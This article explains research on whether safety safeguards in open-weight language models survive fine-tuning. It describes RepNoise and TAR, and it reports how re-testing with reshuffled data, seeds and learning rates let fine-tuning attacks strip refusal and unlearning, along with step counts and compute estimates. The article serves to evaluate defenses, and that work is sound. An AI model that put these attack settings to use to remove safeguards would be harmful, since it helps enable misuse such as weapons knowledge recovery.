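# Testing whether safeguards against fine-tuning hold when the training setup changes

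## What would it mean for a safeguard to survive fine-tuning?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it has learned. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights of their models, called open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The most common way to alter a model is fine-tuning, or further training on a comparatively small set of examples. People use it to adapt a general model to uses such as answering legal questions or providing customer service.

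Before releasing a model, developers usually train it to have some safeguard, a property that limits harmful use. The standard safeguard is refusal. Developers show the model example conversations in which an assistant turns down harmful requests (supervised fine-tuning), then reward the kinds of response that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). A less common safeguard is ignorance. The developer tries to remove dangerous knowledge from the model, a procedure known as unlearning, so that it can't give useful help even when it complies. Later fine-tuning can undo both safeguards. Researchers have therefore proposed defenses, training methods meant to make a safeguard outlast changes to the weights, but it is surprisingly hard to tell whether a defense works.

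### Why refusal comes off so easily

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) traced the weakness to refusal training that mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. They found this by comparing the token probabilities of Llama-2-7B-Chat, a chat model from Meta, with those of the pretrained model it was built from. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, the chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, while the pretrained model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When the researchers started the pretrained model's responses with the opening words of a refusal, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording.

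Their explanation is that ordinary safety training has no way to affect responses beyond the first few tokens. People who write example responses almost never write one that starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. Reinforcement learning scores only the responses the model itself produces, and once those begin with "I cannot", the later tokens of a harmful answer are rarely scored. When the same team fine-tuned the chat model on 100 pairs of harmful questions and answers, the share of harmful responses rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. Fine-tuning changed the first few tokens most.

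In a more recent preprint, *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness inside the network. They found that fine-tuning on just 100 harmless examples could raise the rate of harmful answers from near zero to as much as 85.7%. The fine-tuned model's internal signal for refusal still grew through the middle layers, but a stronger signal for compliance overrode it near the output. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusal. The researchers interpret these results to mean that safety training mostly teaches the model to route requests it already represents as harmful towards a refusal, and that fine-tuning disrupts this routing but leaves the representations unchanged. This is one group's account, but it fits well with the earlier finding that refusal is a thin layer over abilities that remain in the weights.

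Developers might strengthen a safeguard by extending it beyond the first few tokens of a response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a training method that suppresses unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as a standard method at positions 20 to 100, and that better resists attacks in which the attacker supplies the opening words. But fine-tuning is a harder test because it lets the attacker change the probabilities at those later positions too.

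A company that runs a model on its own machines has other protections, such as filtering requests, monitoring outputs and closing accounts. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that none of these apply once the weights are open. Those controls are separate programs on the provider's computers, and a downloaded copy runs on somebody else's. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, extend the point to methods that intervene during fine-tuning or repair a model afterwards, since both work only if the provider controls the process. For an open-weight model, that leaves only whatever safeguards the developer trained in before release.

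Outsiders can sometimes fine-tune closed models too, because some providers sell fine-tuning as a service and weights can leak or be stolen. After a leak or theft, the only safeguards left are those built into the weights.

### One fine-tuning run, from data to test

"We fine-tuned the model and the safeguard held" describes one run, and a run involves many decisions. The 100-example run by Qi, Panda and colleagues is small enough to follow from start to finish.

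Whoever fine-tunes a model first picks the examples, then decides how many to use and whether to wrap each one in the model's chat template, the fixed markers that normally surround user and assistant turns. The trainer (the code that carries out fine-tuning) then usually shuffles the examples. A random seed determines the order, so reusing the seed reproduces it. Some testers turn shuffling off to make their results repeatable, but then they test the safeguard on only one order.

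Next, the trainer takes the examples in groups called batches. Qi, Panda and colleagues used batches of 64, so 100 examples make one full batch and a second batch of 36, and six updates take about three passes through the data. With batches of 4, a single pass would produce 25 smaller, noisier updates.

For each batch the trainer computes a loss, which measures how improbable the model finds the answer in the training example. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the tokens of the answer, the loss is

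−log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − log p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) − …

where p is the probability that the model assigns to a token given everything before it. A confident, correct prediction adds almost nothing, and a surprising token adds a lot. This formula counts only the answer, but many trainers count the prompt as well. Both conventions are legitimate: in their own code, Qi, Wei and colleagues counted only the response when they tested one defense, and every token except padding (filler that brings texts to equal length) when they tested another.

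From the loss comes the gradient, a list with one entry per weight that gives the direction and the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved. In the simplest case the update is

new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient.

The learning rate in this run is 0.00002. The model barely changes if the rate is too small, and the updates wreck it if the rate is too large. The rate can also vary during training. A learning-rate schedule often begins with a warm-up, which raises the rate gradually from near zero, followed by a decay that lowers it again. Testers differ on whether to use a warm-up, how many steps it lasts, and the shape of the decay. Some also clip the gradient, which caps its size.

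Few people use the bare update rule. An optimizer is the procedure that turns gradients into updates, and the usual choice is Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step separately for each weight. AdamW also shrinks all the weights slightly at every step.

Whoever fine-tunes a model also chooses which weights to change. Full fine-tuning changes all of them. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. For a weight matrix W, the model uses W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096 and the narrow dimension is 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or 0.8%. LoRA therefore needs fewer computing resources, which makes it a natural choice for both hobbyists and attackers.

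Finally, the tester stops after some number of steps, saves a checkpoint (one version of the weights) and examines it. The tester has to decide which questions to ask and in what prompt format, whether the model always produces its most probable next token or samples at random among likely ones, and who or what scores the answers.

These choices are all ordinary, and most papers specify them in an appendix. But three reasonable options for each of eight choices give 3⁸ = 6,561 configurations, even with only one seed per configuration.

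### What "durable" claims

Qi, Wei and colleagues call a safeguard durable if nobody can remove it by modifying the model's weights, or if doing so is significantly harder than it would otherwise be. The definition doesn't specify who is modifying the weights or what they are allowed to do.

The average-case question is how likely ordinary users are to lose the safeguard by accident when they fine-tune a model, for example on their firm's documents. The worst-case question is whether any attacker, within stated limits, can remove the safeguard on purpose. Let H(c, s) be the harmfulness of the model after a run with configuration c and seed s. The average-case answer is the mean of H over the runs that ordinary users would plausibly carry out, and the worst-case answer is the maximum of H over every configuration the attacker may use and every seed.

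The same results can look good on the first measure and bad on the second. Suppose an attack works on one seed in five. A tester who runs it once will probably report that the defense held. An attacker who tries five seeds has a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of at least one success, and with ten seeds the chance is 89%. The attacker can also check each result and keep the one that worked. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) make the general point in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that an attacker may be able to cause a failure every time even if it happens by accident only once in a million times.

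The average case still matters. The same authors note that in image recognition, a defense that attackers had bypassed could still make a classifier substantially more robust to everyday corruption of its inputs. A safeguard that an attacker can strip out might likewise spare many well-meaning users an unpleasant surprise. But if someone wants to use a model to cause catastrophic harm, a single successful attack may be enough, so defenses for open-weight models mostly aim at the worst case.

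The worst case is trivial without limits, because an attacker with unlimited data and computing power could train a harmful model from scratch. These limits make up the threat model, which defines what the attacker can do and what counts as success. In Hossain and colleagues' threat model, the attacker has full access to the weights and internal representations, and succeeds if the model complies with more unsafe requests while keeping most of its general ability. The threat models for RepNoise and TAR, two defenses that other researchers have re-tested closely, cover only attackers who fine-tune, so they exclude attackers who delete selected weights (pruning).

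Qi, Wei and colleagues compare this with how safes are rated. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover an hour's work or explosives. The rating is useful because it is limited to a specific kind of attacker, set of tools and length of time. For a model, the tools would be the permitted configurations, and the time would be a budget of training steps or computing power. Somebody would also have to fix in advance the score at which the safeguard counts as broken.

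The comparison makes the model look somewhat more secure than it is. A burglar has to be in the room and must start again at the next house, whereas an attacker who has downloaded the weights can work in private for as long as they like, on as many copies as they can store, and then post the version without the safeguard online for anyone to use.

That matters for the second half of the definition, "significantly harder to remove". A safeguard that blocks removal protects against everyone within the threat model, but one that only makes removal take more training steps, examples, computing time or skill protects against people who lack those resources or won't use them, and only until someone removes it and shares the resulting model. Such a safeguard may still be worth having, as Qi, Wei and colleagues acknowledge, though they did not test for this kind of protection. But the added difficulty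 needs a believable estimate, and the estimates are in dispute. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Stephen Casper and others which found that developers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while outside testers find that the best defenses resist several hundred.

So a claim of durability also needs to state the range of settings it covers. "Resists fine-tuning", with no range attached, covers all 6,561 configurations in the toy count above and every one outside it. Twenty failed attacks would leave almost all of that range untested, and a single successful one would refute the claim. "Resists full fine-tuning on this kind of data, at learning rates between these two values, for up to 1,000 steps, whatever the seed" is a much narrower claim that other people can check.

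### The measures that testers use

Refusal and ignorance call for different tests, and either test needs a companion that checks whether the model still works.

*BeaverTails* (2023) introduced a collection of questions and answers with human judgments of safety. The RepNoise tests use it to measure a model's compliance with harmful questions. A small classifier scores the harmfulness of each answer from 0 to 1, and the tester reports the average. A higher score after fine-tuning means that the refusal safeguard has weakened. The score reflects how harmful an answer sounds, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the content would work.

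*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions that test knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security and cybersecurity. Researchers still use it to judge unlearning methods, as in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026). The biosecurity part, WMDP-Bio, has 1,273 questions with four options each, so blind guessing gives 25%. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the model on which TAR's developers built their biosecurity version, scores about 71% without any defense. With 1,273 questions, the sampling error near 25% is only about 1.2 percentage points, so a score in the low thirties suggests that some knowledge is left. A score of 25% is harder to interpret, because a model can fail to pick the right letter for reasons other than ignorance.

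Like BeaverTails, StrongREJECT covers responses to harmful requests, but it also measures their quality. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) reports that earlier automatic scorers greatly overstated the success of attacks compared with human judges, partly because attacks that get past a model's refusals tend to make it less capable. StrongREJECT's rubric, reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), has a scoring model note whether the response is a refusal and then rate from 1 to 5 how convincing and how specific it is, which yields a score between 0 and 1. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six such evaluators and found that StrongREJECT agreed strongly with human labels, though JADES did better. It also found that the choice of evaluator was itself a source of variation, so the same score from two evaluators is not an equivalent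 result.

MMLU-Pro measures utility, the model's performance on ordinary tasks. It has over 12,000 questions across 14 academic fields, with ten options each, so random guessing would score about 10%. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) reports that scores vary by about 2% with the style of the prompt, compared with 4 to 5% on the older MMLU test. Measuring utility helps identify attacks that remove a model's safeguards but also much of its ability. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without regard to utility, its MMLU-Pro accuracy under full fine-tuning fell from 59% to 18%, and a model in that state is unlikely to help anyone do anything difficult. Their main results therefore count only attacks that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than a tenth of its original value. They used a sample of 560 questions to save computing time. For a model that starts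 at 45%, the permitted loss is 4.5 points and the sampling error of a single score is about 2 points, so a few attacks near the limit could have fallen on either side of it by chance. Asking the same questions before and after fine-tuning should reduce that uncertainty.

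## How do RepNoise and TAR try to resist fine-tuning?

In 2024 two groups published defenses that seemed to survive far more fine-tuning than ordinary refusal training or unlearning did. RepNoise, short for representation noising, tries to destroy the information in a model's internal representations that an attacker could use to rebuild harmful behavior. TAR, short for Tampering Attack Resistance, simulates fine-tuning attacks while the defender trains the model, and adjusts the weights so that those attacks fail. Both groups released their code, so others could re-test the defenses in detail.

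### The RepNoise loss

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) introduces RepNoise, a method meant to remove the harmful abilities that ordinary safety training leaves in the weights. As a model reads text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called its representation, and passes it to the next layer. The last layer converts the final representation into probabilities for the next token. RepNoise is meant to make the representations of harmful text useless to an attacker.

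The defender collects harmful questions and pairs each one with both a harmful answer and a safe one, then trains the model to lower the loss

L = L_retain + α · L_noise − β · L_forget.

L_retain is the ordinary training loss on the safe answers, and lowering it keeps the model fluent. L_forget is the same loss on the harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training raises it and makes those answers less probable. L_noise measures how much the representations of harmful text differ from random draws from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. The constants α and β weight the terms. The team used 10,000 pairs, α = 1 and β = 0.001 in the main experiments. They computed the noise and forget terms at every layer, and took the logarithm of the forget term because it can otherwise grow large enough to dominate the other terms.

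With only the retain and forget terms, training can make harmful answers improbable by changing mostly the last few layers. Rosati and colleagues found that the weights did change most near the output. This leaves an attacker little to repair, because the earlier layers still distinguish a question about picking pockets from one about forging documents, and the last layers can quickly relearn which answer goes with which question. Adding noise might slow this relearning by making the representations of both questions look random. The later layers would then have no reliable way to tell the questions apart, so fine-tuning would first have to rebuild the distinction in the earlier layers, which should take more steps.

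The researchers put this in terms of mutual information, written I(X; Z), which measures how much a representation Z reveals about the input X. The model computes its output Y from Z alone, so the output can't reveal more about the input than the representation does:

I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z).

If I(X; Z) were zero for harmful text, the model's answers could not depend on what the harmful question was. The paper also has a theorem that connects low mutual information to a low probability of training ever reaching the harmful weights. Its proof drops a term for how gradients spread out or converge along the training path, which the researchers acknowledge might matter a great deal. The theorem is a reason to try the loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will resist fine-tuning for any particular number of steps.

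The code also doesn't guarantee that each harmful text has an uninformative representation, as this argument requires. It compares a batch of harmful representations, as a group, with a batch of random draws. A group of points can look perfectly Gaussian even though the position of each point still identifies the text it came from.

The experiments support the idea that the defense has to reach deep into the network. When the team froze the first ten or so layers while training the defense, the weakest attack in their main tests raised the harmfulness score to 0.73, compared with 0.08 for the full method. The defense also needed the forget term. Without it, the same attack raised the score to 0.77, higher than the 0.47 it reached on a model with no defense.

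The evidence that information has disappeared is weaker. The team trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's representations to predict whether text is harmful. With β = 4, the probe became significantly less accurate. With β = 0.001, the setting that resisted attacks better, the probe's accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points on average, which could be due to chance (p = 0.065). A probe for a yes-or-no label could miss the loss of finer detail. Still, the defended model seems to represent the difference between harmful and harmless text about as well as before, so something other than complete removal may explain its resistance.

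### How RepNoise did in its developers' tests

Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails, at three learning rates. Each attack made one pass through the data in batches of 8, so the larger attacks took 1,250 updates. The learning rate warmed up over the first 10% of updates and then decayed. A classifier scored the models' answers to 300 questions that were not in the training data. All three models in the table scored 0.05 before the attacks.

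| Learning rate | Harmful examples | No defense | Retain and forget terms only | RepNoise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | 1,000 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 0.00003 | 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 0.00006 | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| 0.00006 | 10,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 0.00008 | 1,000 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 0.00008 | 10,000 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.12 |

The defender had trained on the same examples that the attacker used, but this overlap made little difference within BeaverTails. When the team trained the defense on 5,000 examples and attacked with 5,000 others, the scores stayed between 0.08 and 0.12. Withholding whole categories of harm, such as crime or violence, from the defense's training data raised the scores to 0.14 at most.

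The defense barely lowered performance on standard tests. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 46% to 45%. But the model became more cautious, fully complying with 71% of harmless questions that sound dangerous, down from 88%.

The RepNoise paper also reports where the defense fails. With 10,000 examples and a learning rate of 0.0003, the harmfulness score reached 0.74. That rate is less than four times the highest one in the table, and the model's text stayed coherent until the rate exceeded 0.0008, so an attacker could defeat RepNoise without ruining the model's output. At 0.00008, a second pass through the 10,000 examples was also enough to defeat it.

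The random seed mattered too. The main results all used seed 42. At a learning rate of 0.00008, the defense survived three passes with seed 17 but failed after one with seed 7. The researchers say they did not average over seeds because the method is so sensitive to them, so each entry in the RepNoise column comes from a single seed.

RepNoise failed most clearly when the attack used different data. An attack with 100 examples built from HEx-PHI questions raised the score to 0.74, whereas the same attack with 100 BeaverTails examples left it at 0.06. After the team extended the defense with 230 other HEx-PHI examples, the HEx-PHI attack reached only 0.01. RepNoise could therefore resist attacks that used a new source of harmful questions if the defender had examples from that source in advance.

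### TAR's two stages

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) focused mainly on removing knowledge from models. They built versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that lacked knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security or cybersecurity, and another version meant to keep refusing harmful requests.

For the knowledge versions, training begins with a step called random mapping. Let h(x) be the model's representation of a token in a restricted text, and let r(x) be a random vector that the code assigns to that token and never changes. Training lowers

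1 − |cos(h(x), r(x))|

together with the ordinary loss on harmless text. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so this loss turns each representation towards its random target (or directly away from it, since the sign doesn't count). RepNoise compares harmful representations with noise as a group, whereas random mapping gives every token a target of its own. The target depends on the token and not on the sentence around it, so a representation that points along it carries little about what the passage means.

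Random mapping by itself cut accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 70.5% to 27.3%, barely above chance. Fine-tuning attacks then raised it back to 61.6% on average. This step therefore hides the knowledge well but does little to stop fine-tuning from recovering it, so most of TAR's resistance must come from the next stage.

That stage is a form of meta-learning, in which a model's training takes account of how the model will respond to further training. Researchers normally use meta-learning to find weights from which a model picks up new tasks quickly. TAR looks for weights from which it picks up the restricted material slowly or not at all. In each of 750 rounds, the code fine-tunes the model on restricted text for 64 steps, as an attacker would. It measures how much the attacked model has recovered, using restricted text that the simulated attack did not train on. Then it goes back to the weights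 from before the attack and changes them in the direction that should make the next attack recover less. In symbols, with θ for the weights, training minimizes

λ_TR · average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ_retain · L_retain(θ),

where the average runs over the simulated attacks. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked model is still ignorant. L_retain keeps the model good at predicting harmless text and keeps its representations of that text close to where random mapping left them. For biosecurity the team set λ_TR to 4 and λ_retain to 1.

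The choice of L_TR made a large difference. When the team used the negative of the attacker's own loss, so that the defender gained whenever the attacker did badly, the attacker's loss rose sharply in the first few steps of the attack and then quickly fell again. Entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, worked better. A perfectly even spread gives a loss of ln 128,256, or about 11.8, on every token. Training for high entropy kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack. For the refusal version, L_TR instead measured whether the attacked model still preferred a refusal to a harmful answer.

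Simulating attacks takes a lot of compute, so the code uses each run to simulate several. It treats intermediate points in the run, for example every fourth step, as the ends of shorter attacks.

### Treating an attack as a shift of the weights

To improve the starting weights, the defender needs to know how a small change in them would affect the weights after the attack. An exact answer means differentiating through all 64 updates, each of which depends on the one before, and that is impractical for a model with 8 billion weights. Tamirisa and colleagues use a shortcut. They write

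attack(θ) = θ + Δ,

where Δ is the total change that the simulated attack made, and they treat Δ as a constant when they compute the gradient. Under that assumption, raising a starting weight by 0.01 raises the attacked weight by exactly 0.01. The code can therefore compute the gradient of L_TR at the attacked weights and apply it directly to the original ones. This is a first-order approximation, because it ignores second derivatives, which describe how the attacker's gradients would change if the attack began somewhere else.

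A made-up model with a single weight w shows what the shortcut does. Suppose the attacker's loss is (w − 1)², so the model is most harmful at w = 1. The defender wants the weight to end up near −1 even after an attack, so the tamper-resistance loss is (w + 1)². The model starts at w = 0, and the attacker takes two steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The attacker's gradient is 2(w − 1), so each step changes w to

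w − 0.1 × 2(w − 1) = 0.8w + 0.2.

The attack moves the weight from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.36, so Δ = 0.36. At the attacked weight, the gradient of the defender's loss is 2 × (0.36 + 1) = 2.72. The defender applies that gradient to the original weight, also with a learning rate of 0.1, which moves it from 0 to −0.272. The same attack from this new starting point ends at 0.186 instead of 0.36, so the defender's loss after the attack is somewhat lower.

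Each attack step multiplies any difference in the starting weight by 0.8, so 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of it is left after two steps. The exact gradient is therefore 2.72 × 0.64 = 1.74. The shortcut gives the right direction but overstates the size, which does no harm here.

With 64 steps, the attack shrinks any difference in the starting weight to 0.8⁶⁴ of its size, which is less than a millionth, so it ends almost exactly at 1 wherever it began. The exact gradient is correctly practically zero, but the shortcut still gives a gradient of 4. A defender using the shortcut would keep pushing w downwards, with almost no effect on where the attack ends.

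A real network has billions of weights and a much more complicated loss, so there may be places where an attacker's training stalls, and TAR's results suggest that it finds some. But the defender can't use the approximate gradient to determine whether a change in the starting weights affects where an attack ends up. The defender has to run the attack again to find out. TAR does this in every round, but only for the kinds of attack it simulates.

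### How TAR did in its developers' tests

The introduction to the TAR paper claims resistance to 28 attack configurations and as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. The detailed results in the revised version cover only 26 configurations for biosecurity and 24 for each of the other two subjects, all with 500 steps and three random seeds. Tamirisa and colleagues revised these results after Qi, Wei and colleagues found that resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the data.

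The configurations vary the data, optimizer, learning rate, schedule and batch size, and two in each set use LoRA. Most differ from a common baseline in only one or two settings, and none uses a learning rate above 0.00004, the highest rate in the simulated attacks.

With TAR, WMDP-Bio accuracy averaged 35.2% across the biosecurity attacks, far below the 64.9% for RMU, an existing unlearning method, though the worst attack may have raised accuracy well above that average. The averages for chemical security and cybersecurity were 27.1% and 28.6%. In one 1,000-step attack, the attacker's loss never fell below 7, even though TAR's training used only 64-step attacks. The same attack overcame LLMU, another unlearning method, in under 20 steps.

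This resistance made the model less capable. Accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to biosecurity fell from 67.3% to 54.7% before anyone attacked the model, and the average loss over the three subjects was 10.6 points. A defender might reasonably prefer to release a smaller model than accept a loss that large.

Tamirisa and colleagues also note that when an attack left WMDP accuracy low, it left general accuracy low as well. Some of the low scores may therefore come from models that the attack broke, not from working models that still lacked the knowledge. In a side experiment that fits this reading, they skipped random mapping, and the model's WMDP-Bio score fell from 47.3% before the attacks to an average of 35.5% after them, even though the fine-tuning was meant to restore knowledge of biology.

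The researchers argue that preserving general ability is the attacker's problem. That seems right if the goal is to stop misuse, but they acknowledge that it can also be a problem for a legitimate user whose data happens to include some restricted biology. Fine-tuning on economics texts worked as intended, raising economics accuracy from 59.7% to 64.7% and WMDP-Bio accuracy only from 28.1% to 30.1%.

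The refusal version of TAR resisted fine-tuning much less well. After five fine-tuning attacks, prompts designed to get around refusals succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the original Llama model. Before any fine-tuning, these prompts succeeded 31.4% of the time against TAR and 14.7% against the original model. They succeeded 74.5% of the time against RepNoise after the attacks, but that test used a Llama-2 model and the others used a Llama-3 model, so the difference can't be attributed to the defense alone.

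According to the paper, TAR's resistance varies under LoRA and at some learning rates outside the range used in training. Every simulated attack used full fine-tuning, the AdamW optimizer, no warm-up and batches of 64. The six biosecurity attacks combined three kinds of data with two learning rates.

Tamirisa and colleagues expect that defenders could easily fix such gaps by simulating more kinds of attack, and one good example supports this. Early versions of TAR failed against attacks that trained on harmless and restricted text in turn. After the team added a 64-step attack of this type to the simulations, WMDP-Bio accuracy after 500-step versions of the attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. This shows that a defender can patch a known weakness, but also that TAR depends heavily on the defender thinking of the attack first.

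### Later defenses of the same kind

The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) groups RepNoise with other defenses that developers apply before release and suggests that the whole group may have similar limits against attackers who adapt.

Several of these defenses also prepare a model for a disturbance that resembles fine-tuning. Booster simulates a small harmful update and trains the model so that such an update lowers the loss on harmful text less. Vaccine disturbs a model's representations during safety training so that later fine-tuning will shift them less. In Rosati and colleagues' tests, Vaccine made a clear difference only against the weakest attack. T-Vaccine builds on Vaccine but disturbs only the layers that matter most for safety, which saves memory.

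CTRL changes the training data instead, rewriting harmless texts so that the model finds them less surprising while keeping their quality.

SEAM and SDD aim to make a model stop working when someone fine-tunes it for harm. SEAM links the model's training on harmful and harmless data so that learning the harmful material damages its general ability. SDD teaches the model to answer harmful questions with fluent but irrelevant text, so that later training it to give harmful answers also makes it worse at other tasks.

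## Does the same attack give the same result with reshuffled data or different training code?

The developers' own tests of RepNoise and TAR largely did not vary the order of the training examples, though any attacker would encounter this variation without trying. Qi, Wei and colleagues reran the developers' attacks on the released models with the examples in five different random orders, and attacks that had failed now sometimes succeeded. When they repeated the attacks with more widely used training code, the attacks broke the defenses more reliably.

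### Five runs with the data reshuffled

The order of the examples matters because each update starts from the weights left by the previous ones. Suppose a model has a single weight w that starts at 0 and is trained at a learning rate of 0.1 on two examples. The first has the loss (w − 1)², which pulls the weight towards 1, and the second has the loss (w + 1)², which pulls it towards −1. Training on the first example and then the second leaves the weight at −0.04, and the reverse order leaves it at 0.04. The gap stays tiny in this model, but the loss of a large network can have ridges, and two runs that land on opposite sides of one may end up far apart. The learning-rate schedule can add to the effect. The RepNoise attacks made a single pass through the data while the rate decayed, so the last few examples barely changed the model.

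Qi, Wei and colleagues tested RepNoise using its developers' code, data, settings and scoring classifier. They changed only the shuffling, which they turned on, and ran each attack with five random seeds. At learning rates of 0.00006 and 0.00008, the worst of the five runs left the defended model with almost the same harmfulness score as the undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat. The developers had reported scores of at most 0.13 at those rates. When the team turned shuffling off again, they reproduced the developers' numbers.

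For TAR, they tested the newer of two released biosecurity models, as the developers had asked, and reran three of the developers' attacks. Each attack trained all the weights for 1,000 steps on restricted biology text, at a learning rate of 0.00002. The attacks differed only in batch size and warm-up:

| Attack on TAR | WMDP-Bio accuracy the developers reported | Best of five reshuffled runs |
|---|---|---|
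| Batches of 32, no warm-up | near chance | above 60% |
| Batches of 64, no warm-up | about 45% | above 60% |
| Batches of 64, 30-step warm-up | near chance | above 60% |

The model scored about 25% before the attacks, and the original Llama model scored about 71%, so each attack could recover most of the lost accuracy when the training data came in a favorable order.

For both defenses, the developers' figures fell within the range of the five new runs. Their results were genuine, but each came from a single run, and results varied widely between runs. Five runs may also miss the worst case. If the seeds are interchangeable, a sixth run has a one in six chance of doing more damage than any of the first five.

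### How the randomness went missing

The RepNoise code had shuffling turned off, so every run with the same dataset used the examples in the same order. It also used greedy decoding, in which the model always produces its most probable next token. Repeating a test could therefore only give the same result. Rosati and colleagues had warned that the outcome depended on the seed, but their main results all used a single seed.

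The TAR code was set to shuffle the data, but it then passed the data to a library from the software company Hugging Face. Qi, Wei and colleagues found that this step could replace the random order with a sequential one, or the tester's seed with the library's default. A tester could therefore enter five different seeds and unknowingly run the same order five times. The team avoided the problem by shuffling the dataset before passing it to the library.

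Tamirisa and colleagues found that the fault had also made the data orders in their original test attacks a subset of those used in TAR's training. The simulated attacks in training had therefore already prepared the model for the orders used in the tests. This is a form of leakage between training and testing, even though nobody had copied any test questions.

After correcting the fault, they ran the same 1,000-step attack with the data shuffled in five different orders. The attacker's loss stayed on a high plateau for about 500 steps in every run, and then the runs diverged.

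The shorter attacks in their revised paper are evidence for TAR. The 500-step versions of the three attacks in the table each gave an average accuracy of 25% over three seeds. If one of an attack's three runs had reached 60% while the other two stayed at chance, the average would have been about 37%. So all nine runs seem to have failed, and reshuffling alone doesn't seem to defeat TAR within 500 steps at these settings.

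The plateau may also explain why the seed matters so much at 1,000 steps. If an attack stalls and then breaks through at a step that varies from run to run, a test that stops at step 1,000 will end some runs before the breakthrough and others after it. On this reading, TAR delays these attacks by an uncertain number of steps but doesn't block them.

The delay hardly hinders an attacker. Qi, Wei and colleagues roughly estimate that a 1,000-step attack with batches of 64 takes about 9 × 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. The H100 chip they used can perform roughly 10¹⁵ per second at its peak, so one chip at 40% of that speed would finish the attack in under 40 minutes.

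### How many failed attacks are enough?

Let p be the probability that one run of an attack removes the safeguard, under a fixed definition of removal such as WMDP-Bio accuracy above 60%. If runs with different seeds are independent, the probability that all n runs fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attack succeeds in 30% of runs (p = 0.3), five runs with different seeds have a 0.83 probability of including at least one success, since the probability that all five fail is 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17.

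Five failures are much weaker evidence that an attack doesn't work. To find what they rule out, one can ask how high p could be before five failures in a row became a surprise. If a surprise means an event with a probability below 5%, the limit is the value of p that solves

(1 − p)⁵ = 0.05,

which is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/5) = 0.45. So after five failures out of five, the tester can say with 95% confidence only that the attack succeeds less than about 45% of the time. The same formula gives the limits for other numbers of runs. The last column assumes that the true success rate is at the limit, and shows how often an attacker with ten attempts would then succeed at least once.

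| Runs, all failed | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) | Chance of at least one success in ten attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | over 99% |
| 3 | 63% | over 99% |
| 5 | 45% | over 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |

A tester needs 59 failures and no successes to bring the 95% upper confidence limit on an attack's success rate down to 5%. For the nine failed 500-step attacks on TAR, the limit is 28% if all three configurations share the same success rate, or 63% for each configuration taken separately.

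These limits are the highest rates compatible with the evidence, so the true rate may be far lower. They also apply only to the configuration the tester ran. Fifty-nine failures with batches of 64 are not direct evidence about batches of 32, and they are even less informative about a different learning-rate schedule.

Running the 1,000-step attack 59 times would take about a day and a half on one H100 at the speed assumed above. Running each of TAR's 26 biosecurity attacks 59 times, at 500 steps per run, would take about 20 days, not including the time to score the results. That is affordable for a company about to release a model but may not be for a university group, and the cost grows with the size of the model.

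A successful run is more informative than a failed one here, because a single success is enough to refute a claim that the attack fails, as it was for the attacks that Qi, Wei and colleagues reran. But the tester would still know very little about how often the attack works. If one of five runs succeeds, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is 0.5% to 72%.

Averaging over seeds can hide how much the results vary. If three runs in ten succeed and reach 60% on WMDP-Bio while the other seven fail and stay at 25%, the average is 35.5%, which no individual run comes close to. A reader could easily conclude that the attack restores a little of the model's knowledge, when each run restores either most of it or none.

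### Swapping the training code

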